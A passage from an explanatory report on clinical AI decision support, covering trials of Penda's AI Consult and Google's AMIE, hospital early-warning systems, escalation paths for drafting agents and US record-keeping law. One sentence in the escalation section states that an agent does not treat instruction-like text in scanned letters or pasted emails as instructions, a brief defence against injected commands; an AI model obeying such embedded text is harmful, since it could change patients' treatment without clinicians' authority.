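The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups. Clinicians had received training, but many were not seeing the red alerts or not acting on them. The compulsory pop-up had made little difference by itself.

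In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Some of the improvement probably came from technical fixes that Penda made around the same time.

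Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts, since the share of visits that started with a red response fell from 45% to 35%. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, so the average could be good even if a few people had started ignoring the alerts.

Ranking clinicians this way is risky because it rewards them for following wrong alerts as well as right ones. A clinician may also be able to clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. A hospital that copies the method should have someone review a sample of overrides and give clinicians credit for the justified ones.

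### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in their study, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). In the first month, before active deployment, the reductions were about 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance.

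These results are encouraging, but OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Visits also took longer with AI Consult. Patients spent a median of 16.4 minutes with a clinician, compared with 13.0 minutes without the tool. A clinician who saw patients back to back for those lengths of time would see about 3.7 an hour instead of 4.6.

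### No clear benefit for patients

The second evaluation, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole groups of patients. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who treated them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

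The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a significant benefit.

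AI Consult improved the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. AI Consult may have become quicker to use, or clinicians may have spent less time on its advice because the trial added no incentives to use it.

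The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would have made the groups more alike.

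Both evaluations tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer one might give better advice, but the advice would still help only if clinicians acted on it.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult in the raw figures, but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI Consult. This is most likely because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

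The invented figures below show how this can reverse a result. Clinic A has more treatment failures than Clinic B, perhaps because its patients are sicker.

| Illustrative treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group does worse overall because most of its patients attend Clinic A, where outcomes are worse. The trial's adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. Its estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, although the method also pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

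The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise and compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures based on the adjusted odds, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had more failures in the raw count.

### Good alerts, poor responses

In the same trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the clinicians' responses justified in only 28.4% of cases.

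Clinicians completely ignored the advice in 232 cases, but the experts judged 716 responses unjustified. At least 484 of those responses therefore came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Some may have fixed only the easiest problem. A hospital that counts only ignored alerts would miss these responses. It may help to limit each pop-up to one problem and one action, and check whether the clinician took that action.

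### Good timing with mixed advice

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested feedback from a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then received the model's feedback and could revise the plan before anyone had ordered a test or told the patient anything, which should have been an excellent time for it. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

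Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38.3%, but tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The revised plans included 27 extra tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive.

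The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. One problem was that only 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed 34% of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and health workers might have chosen more carefully if they had been treating the patients themselves. Still, it seems unwise to give reviewers about four suggestions of mixed quality and rely on them to pick the good ones.

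The study also casts some doubt on the error reductions at Penda. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians who had only the records rated the revised plans clearly better, while the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant improvement. Penda's raters also worked from records, and AI Consult comments on what clinicians write there, so it could improve notes more than care. However, the academic physicians had more training and may have seen long-term benefits that the treating physicians overlooked, for example in patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure.

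### Review in a queue

A queue lets the reviewer choose when to look at a case. Google tested this with guardrailed AMIE, a version of its diagnostic chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It asks patients about their symptoms and history by text but is not supposed to give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It writes a structured note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

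In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a conversational diagnostic AI in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The system withheld medical advice in 90% of them. In the rest, patients received some advice before a physician had reviewed it. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

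Removing the interruption did not make the review reliable in the study. Physicians approved the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but independent physicians rated the decision appropriate in only half. The most common problem was that the reviewer hadn't edited the note properly. In 21.7% of scenarios, the edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis. The researchers say their study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities, since it doesn't replicate existing clinical practice.

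A later study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used live supervision instead. A physician watched over a shared screen while each of 100 patients chatted with AMIE, and could stop the chat if, for example, the patient was at risk of self-harm or the conversation might cause clinical harm. No supervisor had to stop a chat, although with 100 chats the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE did tell these patients about possible diagnoses, and the supervisor corrected any errors as soon as the chat ended. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, which was up to five days after the chat.

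Live supervision lets a physician step in within seconds, but it occupies that physician for the whole conversation. A queue is more practical when the patient can safely wait. In the Boston study, clinic staff had already excluded people who needed emergency care, and a queue requires the same kind of screening.

### Choosing the moment and testing the trigger

For a first anticoagulant order, the best time to show a recommendation is probably after the doctor has entered a drug and dose but before they explain the choice to the patient or send the order. The system could run the safety check and show the agent's draft when the doctor leaves the dose field. A dangerous dose justifies a pop-up. A less urgent problem, such as an overdue routine test, needs only a bell notification. Advice on request is useful for doctors who have a question, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to catch mistakes.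 If the order has already gone out, the warning should go to whoever can still stop the drug, such as the pharmacist or nurse.

Before launch, a hospital can test the trigger in these ways:

1. Run it silently for several weeks. Count the pop-ups each clinician would receive in the busiest hour, and how many would appear after the order had gone out. Agree on acceptable limits before looking at the results.
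2. Try to confuse it. Testers should leave fields half-finished, fill them in out of order, and acknowledge an alert while typing. A problem that hasn't changed should not set off a second pop-up.
3. Measure the delay when everyone is using it. At Penda, responses slowed dramatically as more clinicians used AI Consult at once, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average below three seconds. The slowest responses matter too, because a good average can hide alerts that arrive too late.
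4. Check that alerts appear on clinicians' screens. Early in Penda's rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgments, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.
5. Have local clinicians review several hundred alerts. AI Consult at first objected to missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. A small sample can also miss unsafe advice. Penda's audit of 100 responses from the first version found none, but the trial's experts rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts from the second version at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.
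6. Start with a few clinicians and watch them work. Penda discovered the slow responses this way, after its earlier testing had missed them. Someone on each shift should be able to turn off the pop-ups if they start to disrupt care.

The hospital should repeat the first three tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the layout of the EHR, because either change can alter when and how often alerts appear.

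## Building escalation paths from existing clinical roles

An escalation path is a set route for passing a case to a named role with the authority to act, with time limits and a fallback. Suppose that at 2 a.m. an agent reads a new blood test for a patient on an anticoagulant. The patient's haemoglobin has dropped sharply since the previous morning, which may mean internal bleeding, and the next dose is due at 6 a.m.

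An escalated case gets a faster response if it goes directly to a role that already has the duty to respond, the authority to change treatment and enough staff to do so at 2 a.m. Staff at a separate AI safety desk couldn't examine the patient or cancel a dose, so they would have to phone the ward anyway.

Clinical roles differ in what they can do about the possible bleed. The bedside nurse can check the patient within minutes and hold the dose while asking for advice, but usually can't change the prescription. The responsible physician can change it. A pharmacist can stop a drug that is still in the pharmacy. A rapid-response team, which comes to the ward when a patient suddenly gets worse, can start emergency treatment and arrange a move to intensive care. This case should go first to the physician on duty, or to the rapid-response team if the patient's blood pressure is already falling.

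A randomised project in one emergency department supports using an existing role for escalation. According to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the department added a sepsis flag to the EHR and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3 among 598 patients with sepsis. The department introduced the flag and the message together, so the pharmacist's contribution can't be separated from the flag's.

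### Designing the path

Most of the examples below come from two hospital warning systems. Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, runs the Advance Alert Monitor, which estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 12 hours. CHARTwatch makes similar estimates for patients on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The thresholds and times in the example of a possible bleed are illustrative.

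1. Trigger. The hospital should write the trigger as a rule that staff can test, such as "haemoglobin down by 20 g/L within 24 hours in a patient on an anticoagulant". People should be able to start the path too. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that common warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of events, and that clinicians often notice subtle signs first. In the UK, Martha's Rule lets anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, start an urgent review, as *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* explains.
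2. Recipient. Each alert needs one role that owns it on every shift, and a device that the person in that role carries. CHARTwatch sends alerts to hospital phones that ward teams and charge nurses carry 24 hours a day, according to Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *From compute to care*.
3. Information handed over. The physician needs both haemoglobin results with their times, the drug, the time of the next dose, what the agent has already done and what it could not read. At Kaiser, the nurse who passes on an alert and the nurse who receives it review the case together.
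4. Deadline. The response has to come early enough to leave time for treatment. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores and found that, at the high-risk threshold, the median warning came 11 hours ahead with the best AI score and one hour ahead with another. A three-hour deadline could work with the first but not with the second. For the possible bleed, 15 minutes would be reasonable.
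5. Fallback. If the physician hasn't responded after 15 minutes, the case should go automatically to a named second role, such as the senior physician on call. The second person should get a shorter deadline, because the patient has already waited.
6. Night cover. Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, according to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours per nurse this is just enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, with nothing to spare for holidays or illness.
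7. Closure. The case should stay open until someone has assessed the patient and recorded a decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. Kaiser's rapid-response nurses must record their assessment and action within three hours of the alert, and AHRQ reports that they have consistently complied more than 90% of the time.
8. Return of the outcome to the sender. Whoever sent the case should learn whether the patient was bleeding, the alarm was false or the laboratory had mixed up two samples. Otherwise nobody can improve the trigger. After staff at St. Michael's complained that a few patients generated a great many alerts, the CHARTwatch team began silencing alerts after a patient's fifth.

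### Who received the alert, and what happened

The five best-known deployments sent their alerts to different people. All five used prediction models, not agents that draft orders.

| System | First recipient | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser Permanente | A remote nurse who covers several hospitals | Reads the chart and, if concerned, calls the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician |
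| Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital | A rapid-response nurse who watches a web application | Phones the emergency physician |
| Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), five US hospitals | The clinicians treating the patient | Record on the TREWS page whether they think the patient has sepsis |
| CHARTwatch, St. Michael's Hospital | The ward's physicians and charge nurse | Follow a set pathway that includes vital signs every four hours |
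| Epic Sepsis Model, hundreds of US hospitals | Varies by hospital | Varies by hospital |

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020), Kaiser's evaluation, is the largest. It covered 19 hospitals that launched the programme one after another between 2016 and 2019. It compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient set off an alert with 28,462 in which a patient would have set one off if the programme had been running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second died. The adjusted relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

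Most of the hospitals joined in an order chosen to suit the implementation teams rather than at random. The analysis adjusted for time trends and severity of illness, but Escobar and colleagues could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture had reduced deaths. They also found no changes in treatment or monitoring that would explain the result. Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025) describes intensive care nurses' work in the programme, so the programme continued after the study, but the study's mortality figures are now old.

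*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the launch at Duke of Sepsis Watch, a model that updated each emergency patient's risk every hour. During the six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. That review credits the system with better sepsis care, but its figures for antibiotics and blood cultures predate the launch, so they can't show an improvement. A later study tested the model's predictions on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments elsewhere, but did not measure the effect of the nurses' phone calls.

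There is better evidence on how clinicians responded to TREWS alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts in two years and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. But response times were not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner on well-staffed shifts, when patients would have received better care anyway.

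CHARTwatch may have reduced unanticipated deaths by less than the 26% reported in Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). In the underlying study (Verma, Stukel and colleagues, 2024), deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of general medicine patients after the launch, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00). Deaths also fell on comparison wards without CHARTwatch, from 2.1% to 1.9%, a relative risk of 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). Dividing 0.74 by 0.89 to make a rough allowance for hospital-wide trends gives 0.83, or a reduction of about 17%, and even that is very uncertain.

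The launch also came during the COVID-19 pandemic. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, calculates that the result would lose statistical significance if seven patients' outcomes had been different. It also notes that several of the researchers co-invented CHARTwatch and may gain a stake in the company that acquired it. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* reports a later evaluation by patient group, but that evaluation covers the same period, ending in mid-2022, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

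In an external test on 38,455 hospital stays, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The commentary credits TREWS's better record partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

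The second version of Epic's sepsis model is more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Staff would still have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

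### Was it the model or the response?

Kaiser's study can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the response, because the program also included round-the-clock rapid-response nurses who had no patients of their own. Those nurses might have saved lives without a model. The TREWS study comes closer to isolating the effect of the response, since every patient in the mortality comparison had an alert and only the speed of confirmation differed. If the difference in deaths was causal, it came from what clinicians did after the alert.

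To measure the effect of the alert itself, researchers need to keep the response team the same. Escobar and colleagues describe a small randomised trial by Kollef in which clinicians saw the alerts for some patients but not for others. Patients whose alerts were seen left hospital sooner, but the two groups did not differ in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Escobar and colleagues also cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues, who automated a standard warning score and found that it reduced neither deaths nor transfers, and that ward nurses had largely ignored it.

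In a few before-and-after studies, the main change was how warning scores reached the rapid-response team. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital in Riyadh where ward nurses had calculated the scores by hand and called the team themselves. After a wireless network began sending the scores straight to the team, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports that after a similar change on two UK wards, notifications rose from 405 to 524, while deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. These results suggest that removing a manual step helps, but automatic monitoring may also have measured patients more often or more accurately.

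The newer evidence is mixed. In *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation*, mortality was 7.75% with continuous monitoring and 11.48% before it, a difference that could be due to chance. The study included only patients who moved to intensive care after an emergency call, so earlier calls may simply have brought in patients who were less ill.

A cluster-randomised trial in 74 hospital units had a stronger design. It tested software that analyses nurses' documentation in real time. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the software and 0.95% without it. This is the best evidence here that a warning system can save lives. The software may have worked partly by passing on nurses' concern, since nurses document more when a patient worries them.

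The four health systems in the Epic study missed a good chance to isolate the model's effect. They replaced the first version with the second and left the rest of the workflow unchanged, so comparing outcomes before and after the switch would have shown much more about the model than most launches do. A hospital that upgrades its own model could make that comparison. Until then, it seems wise to pay for the responders first, because none of these studies shows that a model helps when nobody has time to act on it.

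### The staff time that alerts take

The hospital in the example below has 500 inpatients, 10 of whom deteriorate on a given day. Its model triggers an alert for 80% of the patients who deteriorate (its sensitivity) and no alert for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). For simplicity, each patient can trigger at most one alert a day.

True alerts: 10 × 0.80 = 8

False alerts: 490 × 0.05 = 24.5

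About one alert in four is true. As with the traffic-light warnings, most are false because the problem is rare. If each alert takes 10 minutes to assess, the 32.5 alerts take 5.4 staff hours a day. Two deteriorating patients still get no alert.

The alerts won't arrive evenly either. Wong and colleagues found that they were most frequent just after admission. If 13 came within two hours of the evening admissions, handling them would take 130 minutes, too long for a single nurse to finish in that time.

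A remote nurse could screen the alerts first. Suppose the nurse spends 5 minutes on each chart, forwards 7 of the 8 true alerts, and dismisses all but 8 of the false ones.

| Illustrative day | Alerts go straight to the ward | A remote nurse screens them first |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach the ward | 32.5 | 15 |
| Share of those that are true | 25% | 47% |
| Ward staff time | 5.4 hours | 2.5 hours |
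| Remote nurse's time | None | 2.7 hours |
| Deteriorating patients whose alert never reaches the ward | 2 | 3 |

Screening hardly changes the total time, but the ward gets fewer than half as many interruptions, and nearly half of them are real. Screening also misses one more patient, so the hospital needs to check a sample of the alerts that the remote nurse dismisses.

A single hospital would also struggle to justify the post, because somebody would have to be available 24 hours a day to do less than three hours of screening. Kaiser spreads the cost over 21 hospitals, which together produce about 16,000 alerts a year, or 44 a day (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). Smaller hospitals could share a remote nurse, or give the screening to a rapid-response nurse who has no other patients.

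They could also accept fewer alerts. Kaiser's threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and CHARTwatch averaged 2.6 a day for 84 patients. At those rates, 500 patients would generate about 14 and 15 alerts a day respectively, less than half the number in the example. The lower alert rates came with lower sensitivity, about 49% at Kaiser and 56% for CHARTwatch's high-risk group. Clinicians at St. Michael's had asked for no more than two false alerts for each true one, but the figure in use was about 2.7, compared with three in the example.

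### What an agent adds to the path

A prediction model mostly escalates concerns about the patient, but an agent also needs to escalate problems with its own work. The deployments above didn't test this, so the routes below are suggestions based on the same principle of sending each case to someone who can act on it.

| Trigger | Example | What the agent should do | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|---|
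| A failed tool call | The command to stop the anticoagulant returns an error, so the old order is still active. | Check the order's status, try no more than once again, and report that the change did not go through. | The prescriber, before the next dose, and technical support |
| Missing data | The laboratory has not returned the repeat haemoglobin result. | Show the last result with its time, and make no recommendation that depends on the new one. | The bedside nurse, who can find out what happened to the sample |
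| Conflicting instructions | The cardiologist's note says to continue the anticoagulant, and the surgeon's says to stop it before tomorrow's operation. | Draft neither order, and show both notes with their dates. | The responsible physician |
| A request beyond its authority | A nurse asks the agent to restart the drug, but its account may only save drafts. | Leave the draft unsent and name the role that can approve it. | The prescriber on duty |

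A technical failure usually needs to be reported to two people. An engineer can repair the connection to the pharmacy system, but a physician has to decide whether the patient should get the 6 a.m. dose. If only the engineer hears about the problem, the nurse may give the dose while the repair is under way.

A person needs to resolve conflicting instructions, even if the agent is confident about which is right. The agent could follow a surgeon's note because it is more recent than a cardiologist's, but the surgeon may not have known why the cardiologist wanted to continue a treatment. The agent should never treat text in a scanned letter or a pasted email as an instruction just because it is worded like one.

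A failure can also produce no message, and clinicians may then assume the patient is fine. If CHARTwatch can't collect new data, it can use an earlier extract for up to three hours. The software emails the project team when a script fails, and the team has messages ready for clinicians when an unplanned outage starts and ends. Epic's second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems fell into that gap. A hospital whose model has this limitation needs another way to check those patients, such as having a nurse ask screening questions on arrival.

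An outage can also set off hundreds of identical escalations at once. The agent should combine them into one message to the shift lead that lists the affected patients, with those due a dose soon at the top.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

An alert sent to a shared inbox may reach 12 people without any of them being responsible for it. Each can reasonably assume a colleague has dealt with it, particularly at a change of shift. The hospital should therefore assign each alert to the person on duty in a named role, and transfer open cases by name at handover. Before launch, it can send test alerts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to check who answers.

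Duplicate channels cause a similar problem. If the possible bleed appears on the physician's phone, the nurse's screen and the pharmacist's work list, all three may respond or none may. CHARTwatch also uses several channels, but for different purposes. The phone alert prompts immediate action, twice-daily emails help charge nurses assign experienced staff to high-risk patients, and a separate daily email lets the palliative care team offer a consultation. The phone alert still goes to both the physicians and the charge nurse, so a hospital that copies this arrangement should decide which of them must respond.

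Acknowledgement without action is harder to see, because the system may show the case as closed. Penda's compulsory pop-ups had little effect until the clinics began coaching staff. To check for this problem, CHARTwatch's developers looked for evidence of care after each alert. Staff took vital signs as often as the pathway required after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% later. Kaiser's remote nurses recheck the chart to confirm that the evaluation they requested took place. Checking for evidence of care is more reliable than counting clicks, though staff can also enter a standard phrase in the chart out of habit.

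Escalations to staff in existing clinical roles may need a separate channel from the ones those staff already use. *Effect of Smartphone-Based Messaging on Interns and Nurses* notes that excessive messaging may contribute to alert fatigue. A junior doctor who receives 100 messages in a shift could easily miss a warning about a bleed among requests for laxatives and questions about discharge.

The hospital should first try to remove low-value messages from that phone. If it can't remove enough of them, a new channel is worthwhile if it carries only urgent cases and someone is assigned to watch it. Duke gave its rapid-response nurses a separate web application for sepsis. Adding a channel while keeping the old alerts gives staff more alerts to ignore. When Kaiser created its remote team, it replaced the old channel by taking the risk scores off ward clinicians' dashboards.

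## What the law requires to be recorded and kept

People use "audit trail" to mean several different records, and different laws govern them. If a patient has a serious bleed on an anticoagulant and the family asks two years later who chose the dose, staff who promise to check "the audit trail" may mean any of these records.

- The medical record documents the patient's care, including test results, diagnoses and the signed order. The hospital or practice keeps it so that clinicians can treat the patient and account for the treatment later.
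- The access log lists who opened or changed what in the EHR, and when. Its main purpose is privacy and security, for example to catch an employee reading a neighbour's file. The hospital is responsible for it, though the EHR vendor may store it.
- The AI system's log covers what the agent did, such as which results it retrieved, which model version it ran and which commands failed. Engineers use it to find faults, and the vendor often holds it.

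In this case, the medical record might show the dose and the doctor's signature, and the access log might show that the doctor opened the latest kidney result before signing. Only the AI system's log might show that the agent had calculated the dose from an older result. Of the three records, the hospital is most likely to have lost this one after two years, because few laws require anyone to keep it that long.

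### US medical records and access logs

The US has no single federal retention period for all medical records. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must keep records for at least five years, and state law often requires longer. In Texas, physicians must generally keep records for seven years after the last treatment, and hospitals for ten. Medicare's rules also require the responsible person to date, time and authenticate each entry. A doctor who signs an agent's draft must therefore be identifiable, but the rules don't require the record to show that an agent wrote it.

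The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the access log. It binds insurers, most healthcare providers, and vendors that handle patient data for them. Its audit-controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. A separate provision requires regular reviews of the logs. The audit-controls standard doesn't specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs.

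The six-year retention period that many people assume HIPAA requires comes from 45 CFR 164.316, which requires an organisation to keep its security policies and procedures for six years from the date it created them or the date they were last in effect, whichever is later. The same period applies to a written record of any action, activity or assessment that the Security Rule requires the organisation to document.

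The provision doesn't mention raw logs, and the six-year rule seems better read as excluding them, since the audit-controls standard requires a mechanism for recording activity but doesn't define its output as documentation. A log could arguably still fall under the rule as a written record of activity. If logs are excluded, a hospital that deletes them after a year must still keep its deletion policy for six years. Some hospitals keep the logs for six years anyway as a precaution, though the law doesn't clearly require it.

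The Security Rule requires a unique identifier for each user, but its drafters probably didn't have agents in mind. If an agent searches the EHR under a doctor's login, the log will show that the doctor opened a kidney result that no human looked at. It is unclear whether the law requires a separate account for the agent, but a hospital needs one to tell from its access logs whether the doctor or the agent opened a record.

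The hospital should also check its contract with the vendor. Under HIPAA, the contract must require the vendor to return or destroy patient data when the contract ends, if feasible. A hospital that changes vendors without first getting a copy of the agent's log may lose it.

### Pending and recent changes to HIPAA

The US Department of Health and Human Services proposed an extensive revision of the Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalised it. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda lists the revision as a "long-term action" and projects final action in July 2027. The previous agenda had projected May 2026. As Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out, agenda dates are only estimates and the existing rule still applies, so a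 vendor that describes the proposal's requirements as current law is wrong.

The department published a final change to a different part of HIPAA, the Privacy Rule, on 19 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*. It shortens the deadline for answering patients' requests for their records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days.

The right of access may also cover the agent's output, because it extends beyond the medical chart to other records that an organisation uses to make decisions about a patient. A recommendation that a doctor relied on could well qualify, while an engineer's error log probably wouldn't. The hospital should decide which parts of the agent's output it would hand over before a patient asks, because 15 days leaves little time to get them from a vendor.

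### Federal certification no longer requires decision-support disclosures

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets criteria for certifying EHR software. In 2024 its HTI-1 rule added transparency requirements for "predictive decision support interventions". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the term covered technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output, whatever the level of risk. An agent built on a language model would generally fit the definition.

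HTI-1 required certified software to give users access to "source attributes", such as a tool's intended use, its training data and how its developer had tested it. People often called this a model card. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. These requirements could help a hospital choose an agent, but they concerned the tool in general and did not produce a record of what it recommended for an individual patient.

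The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source-attribute requirements and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

ONC's original proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association objected that this could shift risk and cost from developers to providers. ONC eventually removed 14 criteria and kept all those on privacy and security. Certified EHRs must therefore still be able to produce an access log that the software can't alter or delete. This requirement covers only the software's capabilities and doesn't set how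 long hospitals must keep the log.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) notes that certification is voluntary for developers. But few hospitals can ignore it, because providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The article also warns that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and non-discrimination law.

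A hospital that wants the old disclosures will now have to negotiate for them. It makes sense to write them into the contract, along with access to the agent's logs, because HTI-1 didn't guarantee that access. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says the government could propose another rule, HTI-6, before the end of 2026.

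### Where 21 CFR Part 11 applies

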